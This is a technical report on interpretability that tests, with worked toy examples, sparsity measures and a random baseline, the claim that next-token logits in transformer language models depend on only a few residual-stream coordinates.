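# Do next-token predictions depend on a few residual-stream coordinates? Measuring and testing the claim

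## The residual stream and the claim that few coordinates decide a prediction

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many interpretability researchers use, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to the research notes *Algorithms in a real LLM*. Some researchers believe that a given prediction rests on only a few dozen of those numbers. Whether that is true depends a good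 deal on what "rests on" means.

### From a token to a probability

The residual stream at a position starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP part (also called the feed-forward network), which works on one position alone. Each part takes in the current vector, computes an output of the same length and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the usual source for this description, points out that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all previous layers' outputs. A layer cannot overwrite what is already there, and can at most cancel an earlier output by adding its negative.

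The whole path looks like this:

```
token
  → embedding (d numbers)
  → + attention output → + MLP output      layer 1
  → + attention output → + MLP output      layer 2
  → ... the same again, up to the last layer
  → final residual vector h (d numbers)
  → final normalisation
  → multiplication by the unembedding
  → one logit for each token in the vocabulary
  → softmax
  → one probability for each token in the vocabulary
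```

The steps after the last layer matter most for what follows. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. Llama and Qwen models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of all d numbers and then multiplies it by a learned weight γ of its own:

$$u_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the d numbers and usually adds a learned constant at the end, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out in their survey of the machinery. The unembedding is a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the normalised vector u by the row for token t gives that token's score, its logit:

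$$\ell_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} W_{t,i}\, u_i$$

The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

A logit is a sum of d products, one per number in the residual-stream vector, so we can ask whether a few of those products make up most of the sum. A single logit doesn't determine a token's probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can reverse it.

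### Coordinates and directions

A coordinate is one of the d numbers (for example, d = 4,096) in the residual-stream vector as the model stores it. Papers often call this a "dimension". A direction is any unit vector in the d-dimensional space, and the residual stream's component along a direction is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Each coordinate's axis is a direction that gives weight to only that coordinate. A basis is a set of d independent directions that can be combined to write the vector, and the coordinate axes form the model's native basis.

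The number of non-zero coordinates in a vector depends on the choice of axes. The vector (3, 4) has two, but if the axes are rotated so that the first points along (0.6, 0.8), the same vector becomes (5, 0), which has one. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a single direction can draw equally on every coordinate, as the direction with 1/64 in every position does. A model could therefore compute something using only one direction but all of its coordinates.

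In theory, the native basis should not matter. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. (They set normalisation aside here; one can fold its learned weights into the next matrix.) A short list of important coordinates would then be an accident of how the model stores its vector. But Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models. It provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights during training and scales the adjustments separately for each dimension. This gives some reason to look for sparsity among coordinates.

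### Eleven to ninety out of thousands

The boldest published form of the claim comes from a July 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where members publish their own work. In it, an independent researcher described a new tracing method and reported, from experiments with models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that logits often "rely heavily" on just 11 to 90 coordinates out of thousands. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be between 0.3% and 2.2% of the vector. The researcher took this as a sign of very sparse and specialised internal representations.

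The post is an informal research report that has not been peer reviewed. The author reported spending about ten dollars on GPU time for the experiments and still looking for someone to endorse the paper for a preprint server. The code is public and the number may still be right, but the number needs independent support before anyone builds on it.

The author also fairly describes the method as "causally naive". The method tracks what attention heads and neurons add to the stream, rescales these additions to account for the normalisation, and records which of them ended up in a token's logit. It does not remove anything from the model to see whether the prediction changes. A coordinate can supply a large part of a token's logit even when the model would have predicted that token without it, so the word "rely" is too strong for what the method shows.

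Researchers usually test for dependence by ablation. They replace the values along chosen coordinates or directions with zero, their averages, or their values on another input, and measure how the output changes.

### What the claim could mean

A small set of important coordinates may be specific to one prediction or fixed for the whole model. The method in the LessWrong post gives each prediction its own list, because a first pass through the model finds the critical coordinates and a second can then record what went into them. Such a list is weaker evidence than a fixed one because it is chosen after the fact, and some products in any long sum will be larger than others. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) offers some evidence for a fixed list. Masking one hidden dimension at a time made almost no difference to accuracy on an abstract algebra test for most dimensions, but for a very small number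 accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Those few may well do a general job that every prediction needs, as one would suspect of outlier dimensions, which have extreme values on most inputs. They would then be important without being where the model picks "cup" over "glass".

The members of the set might also be directions unrelated to the native coordinates. At the final layer, any single logit depends on exactly one direction of the normalised vector, the token's row of the unembedding. This holds for every model with a linear readout, trained or not, so a claim about few directions is interesting only if it covers more than one logit. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) makes such a claim. In eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda starts from the unembedding direction of the token the model currently predicts and adds the directions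 along which the remaining vectors vary most from prompt to prompt. On prompts that call for a simple one-token answer, this region has fewer than 20 effective dimensions (a count that gives little weight to directions with little variation), and the number stays about the same in wider models. The number rises with prompts that require the model to distinguish more things, so it partly measures how narrow the questions were.

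The discussion so far could apply to the final vector alone, which is followed only by the normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax. Coordinates in layer 10 are different because twenty-odd later layers can still use them, leave them unused or replace them. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied earlier layers by training a linear correction for each one, a "lens", that predicts the model's final output from the intermediate vector. In the two 32-billion-parameter models they use as illustrations, the eventual token was already the lens's top candidate at roughly 20% of positions from the first layer on. They cite earlier work in which a lens needed only 3% to 10% of the available dimensions to do as well as an unrestricted one, which in a stream of 4,096 numbers would be about 120 to 410 directions.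 Lombardo and colleagues note that this means a compressed linear map can extract the prediction, not that the residual stream itself is low-dimensional. The researchers also trained and attached the lens themselves, and the model's own later layers may not use the information it extracts.

Finally, a set of coordinates can be necessary for a prediction or sufficient for it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish activations that are "necessary to maintain" a behaviour from those that are "sufficient to restore" it, and stress that neither property implies the other. The removal test ablates the set and keeps the rest to check whether the set is necessary, while the keep-only test ablates everything else to check whether the set is sufficient.

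Researchers sometimes test whether a direction is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found that a single direction was sufficient to make a model's responses derail, and in a second experiment removed that direction at all 80 layers. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The behaviour therefore mostly depends on the direction, but 14 responses still derailed without it. These experiments tested whole responses, not next-token predictions, and "sufficient" there means enough to cause the behaviour in a model that is otherwise intact. A keep-only test is much more demanding because it removes the rest of the stream. Guda's results suggest why it might fail. The large remainder of the stream aligns little with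 the next token, but interventions on it show that generation depends on it at every step.

Removal tests have their own weakness in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which compensate when researchers remove the head that normally does a task. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A set of coordinates can therefore look dispensable in a removal test even though the intact model uses it all the time.

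### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary model has 1,000 coordinates and only three tokens to choose from after "She poured the milk into the". Three of the coordinates have large values. The table splits each logit into the part that comes from those three coordinates and the part from the other 997.

| | "cup" | "glass" | "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large coordinates | 6 | 6.5 | 0 |
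| The other 997 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |

The model predicts "cup", with a probability of about 92%. Three coordinates out of a thousand supply two thirds of the winning logit, and a bookkeeping method would put them at the top of its list. Now set the three to zero. Only the second row is left and "bowl" wins, so the three are needed. Keep the three and set everything else to zero, and "glass" wins, so they are not enough. (Zeroing coordinates also changes the divisor in RMSNorm, but that rescales all the logits by the same factor and leaves their order alone.)

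If the three coordinates gave "glass" 5 instead of 6.5, and the others gave "bowl" 2 instead of 4, the three would still supply two thirds of the logit for "cup". But "cup" would now win with the three alone, 6 to 5, and also without them, 3 to 2. The three would now be enough for the prediction and no longer needed for it. Because their share of the logit is the same in both cases, counting large contributions cannot replace either test.

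We can use the same toy model to distinguish the other readings of the claim. If we rotate its residual stream together with all its matrices, the logits stay the same, but the information that was in three coordinates now lies along three directions that mix all thousand axes. The prediction then still depends on a few directions, but no longer on a few coordinates. If we instead give the original model a sentence about posting a letter, three different coordinates may supply most of the winning logit. In that case, each prediction depends on a few coordinates, but no small set of coordinates accounts for all the model's predictions. We also can't infer anything about earlier layers from the table, because the last MLP may have filled the three coordinates from information that was spread over the entire stream until then.

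### Why a short list would be useful

If the strong form of the claim held, tracing a prediction would take little work. The LessWrong post counts about 130,000 attention heads and neurons that write to the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B. With a reliable list of fifty coordinates, one would only have to look at what each head and neuron added to those fifty. Elhage and colleagues hope that this kind of reverse engineering will help explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. The amount of work matters for that purpose because an auditor has many predictions to trace.

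A wrong list could do harm in the same setting. In the first version of the toy model, someone who watched only the three large coordinates would expect "glass" and could not explain why the model chose "cup". Something similar may happen in real models. Xu compared changes of equal length to the final vector in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Changes along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average altered the predicted probabilities several times as much, apparently because those directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. This result is about directions and may not hold for coordinates. But an auditor who keeps the list short by including only the parts of the vector that move the logits most could drop the part that decides between "cup" and "glass".

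## Splitting a logit into contributions from single coordinates

A logit is a sum of one product per coordinate, so it can be split exactly among the coordinates. The result depends on which quantity one splits. For the same prediction, splitting the raw logit of "cup" can make the prediction look very sparse, while splitting the difference between the "cup" and "glass" logits can show that different coordinates contribute most.

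### The formula

Substituting the RMSNorm formula into the formula for the logit of token t gives

$$\ell_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{h_i}{\sigma}\,\gamma_i\,W_{t,i}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

where σ stands for the root mean square and the other symbols are as before. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Each product in the sum is the direct contribution of one coordinate to one token's logit. Contributions can be negative, and large ones with opposite signs can cancel.

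γ and W are the same for every input, so one can multiply them in advance to get a single matrix with entries γ_i W_{t,i}. Researchers call this folding γ into the unembedding. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying how language models work internally, does this by default when loading a model, and its developers argue in *further comments* that it never makes sense to treat the two separately. If γ_i were twice as large and every token's W_{t,i} half as large, the model would make exactly the same predictions. A large γ_i alone therefore doesn't show that a coordinate matters, and neither does a large normalised value. The contribution avoids this problem because it depends on γ_i and W_{t,i} only through their product.

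For models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, the formula has two more parts. In the notation of Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, μ is the mean of the coordinates, σ is now their standard deviation and β is a learned constant:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma_i\,W_{t,i} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i\,W_{t,i}$$

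For each token, the second sum adds the same amount to the logit on every input. It is best to keep this amount separate from the contributions of the coordinates.

Mean subtraction makes the contributions slightly ambiguous. The values h_i − μ sum to zero, so adding the same number to all of a token's folded weights changes each coordinate's contribution but not the logit. TransformerLens removes the ambiguity by shifting the weights so that their mean is zero. According to its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should turn this step off for models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean. Contributions therefore depend slightly on a convention in GPT-2, but not in Llama and Qwen models.

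### Four coordinates by hand

Suppose a model with RMSNorm has four coordinates and two tokens, and its final vector after "She poured the milk into the" is (8, 4, −4, 2). The squares add up to 100 and their mean is 25, so σ is 5.

| Coordinate | h | h/σ | γ | Normalised value | W, "cup" | W, "glass" | Contribution to "cup" | Contribution to "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
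| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −4 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Logit | | | | | | | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The exponentials of 6 and 5 are about 403.4 and 148.4, which add up to 551.8. Dividing each by that total gives "cup" a probability of 73.1% and "glass" 26.9%.

All four coordinates have the same σ. If it were 2.5 instead of 5, every contribution would double, the logits would be 12 and 10, and the probability of "cup" would rise to 88%. Coordinate 1 would still supply two thirds of the logit for "cup", because the factor 1/σ cancels in any ratio of two contributions. So σ can change the model's confidence but not the relative sizes of the contributions, which γ can change. In the example, coordinate 4 has the smallest stored value but the largest normalised value, because its γ is 5.

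### Landed writes

The tracing method behind the figure of 11 to 90 coordinates uses the same ingredients. Its author defines a "landed write" as the amount that an attention head or neuron adds to a coordinate, divided by σ and multiplied by γ. Since the final vector is a sum of such additions, we can split the logit by component and by coordinate at once:

$$\ell_t = \sum_k \sum_i \frac{w_{k,i}}{\sigma}\,\gamma_i\,W_{t,i}$$

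Here w_{k,i} is what component k added to coordinate i. Summing over the components gives the direct contribution of one coordinate, while summing over the coordinates gives the direct contribution of one component, which researchers call direct logit attribution.

At least one common interpretability tool, TransformerLens, accounts for the rescaling, although the LessWrong post argues that most tools miss it. Its *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* includes a function that applies a layer's normalisation to each component separately, using the scale saved from the model's run. The library has usually folded γ into the next matrix already, so the result is the same product, and computing a landed write at the last layer is already a standard step under another name.

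If a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 31 each add 0.001 to the same coordinate, their direct contributions to any given logit are equal, because the final normalisation applies the same σ to the whole vector. The post's author measured how much the normalisation inside each layer rescales a write. In Mistral-7B, it multiplies a write by 176 on average at the attention part of layer 2 and by only 5.8 at layer 31. The author concluded that the same write has about thirty times the impact in the earlier layer. This is reasonable if "impact" means the size of the write in that layer's input, since an addition of 0.001 reaches the attention heads of layer 2 as 0.176. But the model uses the rescaled number only to compute the layer's output, which it adds to the unscaled stream, as the author acknowledges in a note on implementation.

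The scaling factors are also not evidence for or against sparsity. In one of the post's illustrations, three neurons add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a coordinate, and a factor of 4 turns these into 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The neurons' shares are 50%, 30% and 20% before and after. Only differences in γ could change the shares between coordinates, and an average factor for a whole layer doesn't show those differences. The author was surprised that each coordinate's factor stays much the same from prompt to prompt, but γ never changes, so the finding is only that σ is fairly stable.

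The contributions themselves must support the sparsity claim. Another weakness of the post is that it splits each token's logit without comparing that token with any other.

### Choosing what to split

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a coordinate can contribute a lot to a raw logit without affecting the prediction. Coordinate 1 adds 4.0 to both tokens' logits. If its unembedding entries were 50 instead of 5, both logits would rise by 36 and the probabilities would still be 73.1% and 26.9%. However, coordinate 1 would then contribute 40 of the 42 points in the logit for "cup", about 95%, which would make the prediction seem to depend on a single coordinate.

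One remedy is to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. For each coordinate this means replacing the token's unembedding entry with its distance from the average entry:

$$\ell_t - \bar{\ell} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{\sigma}\,\gamma_i\,(W_{t,i} - \bar{W}_i)$$

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses this centred target to trace credit for a prediction back through GPT-2 and Pythia models. The aim is to measure how much a component raises the token's probability relative to a uniform baseline, which the raw logit doesn't measure. TransformerLens centres the unembedding by default for a similar reason, so that components that merely add something to every logit mislead researchers less. As a result, two people studying the logit of the same token, one with TransformerLens's defaults and one with the original weights, can get different lists of coordinates.

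Another remedy is to subtract the logit of one particular rival, r:

$$\ell_t - \ell_r = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{\sigma}\,\gamma_i\,(W_{t,i} - W_{r,i})$$

This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. In the example, the difference is 6 − 5 = 1, and the ratio is 73.1 / 26.9, or about 2.72, whose natural logarithm is about 1.

With only two tokens, the centred logit is always half the difference, so the two targets rank the coordinates identically. With a third token, the rankings can differ. Suppose "bowl" has the unembedding entries 5, 0, 0 and −0.6, so that its contributions are 4.0, 0, 0 and −1.2 and its logit is 2.8. The probabilities are then 71.0% for "cup", 26.1% for "glass" and 2.9% for "bowl".

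| Coordinate | Raw logit of "cup" | "cup" minus the vocabulary mean | "cup" minus "glass" | "cup" minus "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Coordinate 1 contributes most to the raw logit, coordinate 2 to the centred logit, and coordinate 3 to the logit difference between "cup" and "glass". Coordinate 3 contributes least to the raw logit, so a short list of the largest contributors would omit it, even though it is the only reason the model gives "cup" a higher logit than "glass".

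The centred logit is clearly better than the raw one, but it compares "cup" with an average token, and nearly all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are implausible after "She poured the milk into the". The coordinates that contribute most to the centred logit may therefore be those that separate drinking vessels from everything else, as coordinate 2 does here on a small scale. That separation is part of the prediction, but probably not the part most people mean when they ask why the model predicted "cup".

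The logit difference from a rival token fits that question better. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain why a model continues a sentence with "has" rather than "have". The paper attributes the choice to words in the prompt rather than to coordinates, and in its example the largest share goes to "report", the noun that the verb has to agree with. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the rival, and TransformerLens' developers warn that the choice of tokens is "both important and difficult". Coordinate 2 is again the most important when the rival is "bowl", but a claim that few coordinates decide a prediction should still name the rival or hold for several plausible ones. The figure of 11 to 90 does neither. The number of coordinates needed to reach a given share of a target can also differ for each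 column of the table.

### What a direct contribution leaves out

A direct contribution covers only the last step, from the final vector to the logits. Chen and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution misses whatever a component does through later layers. The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why one can't simply add the missing part. If we add a vector to the stream at some layer, all later attention and MLP parts receive a different input and their outputs change non-linearly, so the final vector is no longer the old one plus the added vector. A coordinate in an early layer can have no direct contribution and still be essential.

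Even for the coordinates of the final vector, σ is still in the way. The contribution formula uses the σ from the model's actual run, although σ itself depends on every coordinate. Baroni and colleagues distinguish attribution with a saved σ from the direct effect, for which one subtracts the component from the final vector, normalises again and compares the logits:

$$\text{direct effect on } \ell_t = \ell_t(h) - \ell_t(h - w)$$

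A coordinate's contribution to a logit can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Coordinate 1 contributes 4.0 to the logit of 6 for "cup", but removing it lowers the logit only to 3.33, not to 2, because σ also falls from 5 to 3, which enlarges the remaining contributions. Coordinate 1 contributes nothing to the lead of "cup" over "glass", yet removing it increases that lead from 1 to 1.67 and, in the two-token version, raises the probability of "cup" from 73% to 84%.

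This example exaggerates the effect because coordinate 1 accounts for 64% of the vector's squared length. An ordinary coordinate in a stream of 4,096 numbers accounts for about 1/4,096 of it, so removing it would barely change σ. *further comments* advises treating the scale as a constant in most cases, but reconsidering when the part under study is a large fraction of the whole vector. Attention heads, unusually large coordinates and sets of many coordinates may all be large enough.

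Even an exact direct effect wouldn't show what purpose, if any, a contribution serves. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread decomposed the prediction that completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in a one-layer transformer, where a logit splits into separate paths. They could read off each path's contribution, but they couldn't tell which weights improve the model's predictions and which produce noise that the model tolerates.

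### Models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between attribution and direct effect, then removed its cause by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of the four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) with a fixed average. Changing every LayerNorm at once would have broken the models, so they changed one at a time and retrained a little after each change. On a filtered set of texts, the finished models' loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

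They then calculated both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 passages. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model, and 58% in a control model that had the same amount of retraining but kept its LayerNorms. In the model without LayerNorm the error was zero, because recalculating a constant changes nothing. In a normal model, then, attribution can be off by about half for components as large as attention heads. The error should usually be much smaller for single coordinates, but the researchers did not measure it.

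The retrained models also show that σ itself affects the model's confidence. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which affect all logits about equally. A forum post by the same team, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explains that these neurons write along directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. This lengthens the vector, so the normalisation shrinks all logits together and the model becomes less certain. A list of direct contributions would show almost no effect from these neurons. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of three of them in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, though the researchers suspect that the disabled neurons are only part of the reason.

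Exact attribution at the last step did not make attribution at earlier layers more accurate. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. They applied it to the residual stream before each layer, on 480 prompts that require the model to pick the right name. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, so the errors must come mainly from other non-linear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs.

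All of this evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. The paper's version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the more cautious title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claims only that these models can do without the layers. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) introduces a newer method that gradually phases out normalisation on one schedule for the whole model. But by default it keeps the final normalisation to hold the scale of the vector steady, and while that layer remains, a saved σ gives only an approximate direct effect on the logits.

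## Counting the coordinates that matter, and what chance alone would give

In Llama-3.1-8B, splitting one logit produces 4,096 contributions, which are too many to judge by eye. Researchers therefore reduce them to a single number, such as how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach the logit. To interpret this count, we need to know what to expect from a model with no sparsity. For the most obvious way of counting, that baseline is about 120, so a count of 90 should be compared with 120 rather than with 4,096.

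### Four summaries of the same list

Suppose a model has eight coordinates, and their contributions to the logit of "cup" are 5, 4, 3, 2, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The logit is their sum, 4.

The coverage count is the smallest number of coordinates whose contributions reach a stated share of a total. If we sort the contributions from largest to smallest and want a share p of the logit ℓ, it is

$$k(p) = \min\{k : c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(k)} \ge p\,\ell\}$$

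The largest contribution, 5, already exceeds the logit, so one coordinate is enough. The count changes if we use a different total. The positive contributions add up to 14, and it takes two coordinates to reach half of that. The squared contributions add up to 84, and it takes three to reach half.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^4} = \frac{84^2}{1332} \approx 5.3$$

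The participation ratio equals n when n contributions have the same size and the rest are zero. If one of those n contributions shrinks, the ratio falls to a value between n − 1 and n. This is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" version of rank.

Papers use the name for several quantities. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the formula to a set of text embeddings, with the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix in place of the c². The result is the number of directions in which the embeddings vary, not the number of coordinates in use. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) does the same for a network's activations, and also applies the formula to the singular values of its weight matrices. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings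 of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts coordinates, but with absolute values instead of squares, (Σ|c|)²/Σc². For the eight contributions above, that gives 6.9 instead of 5.3.

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|c|_{(k)}}{\sum_i |c_i|}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

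It is 0 if all contributions have the same size and close to 1 if a single coordinate makes the entire contribution. In the example it is 0.23.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Without subtracting the mean (most statistics software does subtract it), the formula is

$$K = \frac{d\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2} = \frac{d}{PR}$$

which is 1.5 here. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, leave out the factor d, so their version is exactly one over the participation ratio. A paper that reports both numbers for the same list has therefore reported one piece of evidence, not two.

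The next table compares the example with two other lists that also add up to 4.

| | 5, 4, 3, 2, −1, −2, −3, −4 | One 4 and seven zeros | Eight times 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates needed to reach the logit | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | 5.3 | 1 | 8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 1.5 | 8 | 1 |

The first two lists have the same coverage count, although the first spreads its contributions over all eight coordinates and the second uses only one. The other measures differ clearly between them.

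### What the measures miss

Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of them taken from research on inequality, and only the Gini coefficient met all six. Kurtosis failed the "Robin Hood" criterion, which requires a list to become less sparse when some of a large value is moved to a smaller one. For example, changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) raises kurtosis slightly, from 0.656 to 0.659, when it should fall. They also found that kurtosis hardly changes until a list is already quite sparse.

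The participation ratio is still better than the Gini coefficient for measuring how many coordinates a prediction uses. Appending a thousand zeros to a list raises the Gini coefficient but doesn't change the participation ratio. If we append a copy of the whole list instead, the participation ratio doubles and the Gini coefficient stays the same.

But a single very large value can sharply lower the participation ratio. Suppose one coordinate contributes 30 and the other 4,095 contribute 1 or −1 each. The ratio is then 31, although the large coordinate holds only 18% of the sum of squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out that effective rank, a related measure based on entropy, is more sensitive to the tail of small values. For the squared contributions here, effective rank is about 1,470. Real models have outlier dimensions, so both measures are worth reporting.

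Hurley and Rickard define sparsity on magnitudes only, and the Gini formula fails on signed values. If we put the eight signed contributions into it and divide by their sum, the result is 3.6, when the maximum should be 1. The participation ratio and kurtosis still work on signed values because they use even powers, which remove the sign, but this means they can't distinguish a contribution that supports "cup" from one that opposes it. If all eight contributions were made positive, the logit would rise from 4 to 24, but the participation ratio would stay at 5.3. Of the four measures, only the coverage count uses the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel in it.

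### Cancellation

In the example, the positive contributions add up to 14 and the negative ones to −10, so the logit is 4. Adding the largest positive contributions until they reach 4 uses less than a third of the positive total and none of the negative contributions. The smaller the logit is relative to the two totals, the fewer coordinates it takes to reach it.

Components can cancel each other too. Janiak et al., in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, identified attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, so those earlier heads can appear to contribute to a logit they no longer affect. Summing all the writes to a coordinate avoids this problem because the erased part drops out of the sum. The contributions of different coordinates can still cancel, which requires no special mechanism because it happens in any long sum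 of positive and negative terms.

### The random readout model

To see how much cancellation to expect, we can calculate the coverage count for a last step with no built-in sparsity. This calculation is original to this report.

Suppose every normalised activation is 1 or −1, so that all coordinates are equally active, and every entry of the unembedding is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The choice of standard deviation doesn't affect the counts, because it scales all the contributions equally. The model has d = 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the same as the Llama 3 family. *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) includes a printout of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,256 output rows and no output bias.

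Each contribution is then a standard Gaussian number. A token's logit is the sum of 4,096 of them, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √4,096 = 64.

The model predicts the token with the largest of 128,000 such logits. A Gaussian number exceeds 4.32 standard deviations with a probability of 1 in 128,000, and the expected maximum is slightly higher:

$$4.32 + \frac{0.577}{4.32 + 1/4.32} \approx 4.45$$

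The winning logit is therefore about 4.45 × 64 ≈ 285.

Because this token won, its contributions are slightly higher than average, with a mean of m = 285/4,096 ≈ 0.07 and a standard deviation still almost exactly 1. It won because of a small upward shift across all 4,096 contributions, rather than a few enormous ones.

Now take every contribution above some cut-off τ. With a = τ − m, φ for the standard Gaussian density and Q for the probability of exceeding a value, the expected sum of these contributions is

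$$d\,[\varphi(a) + m\,Q(a)]$$

This equals 285 when a ≈ 1.89, which puts the cut-off at about 1.96. The number of contributions above it is

$$d\,Q(a) \approx 4096 \times 0.030 \approx 120$$

About 120 coordinates, or 3% of the vector, thus add up to the entire winning logit in a model where all coordinates are equally important. This is possible because the positive contributions add up to about 1,780 and the negative ones to about −1,495. The 120 largest supply only 16% of the positive side. (Whether they would also be enough to make the token win is a matter for the keep-only test.)

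Vocabulary size hardly affects the count, which would be about 110 with 32,000 tokens. Width has a larger effect because the logit grows with the square root of d, while the number of available coordinates grows with d. The count would be about 90 (4.5% of coordinates) at a width of 2,048 and about 160 (2%) at the 70-billion-parameter model's width of 8,192. Even under the random readout model, then, we would expect wider models to use a smaller fraction of their coordinates.

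Chance can make logit differences look even more sparse. The top two candidates have similar logits, so the difference between them is small compared with the sums being subtracted. In the random readout model, the top logit exceeds the second by about 14 on average. Each coordinate's contribution to that difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the three largest of 4,096 such contributions typically add up to 14 or a little more. Three coordinates would then appear to decide the prediction, even though the model has no sparsity. The logit difference is still the right quantity to split by coordinate, but counting how many of the largest contributions add up to it is a poor way to find out how many coordinates produce it.

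### Squared length

Squares can't cancel, so measures based on them are safer. They still need a baseline, because even in a dense vector some entries are larger than others.

Consider a long vector of independent Gaussian numbers. The fraction of coordinates whose absolute value exceeds t is 2Q(t), and these coordinates hold the following fraction of the vector's squared length:

$$2\,[\,t\,\varphi(t) + Q(t)\,]$$

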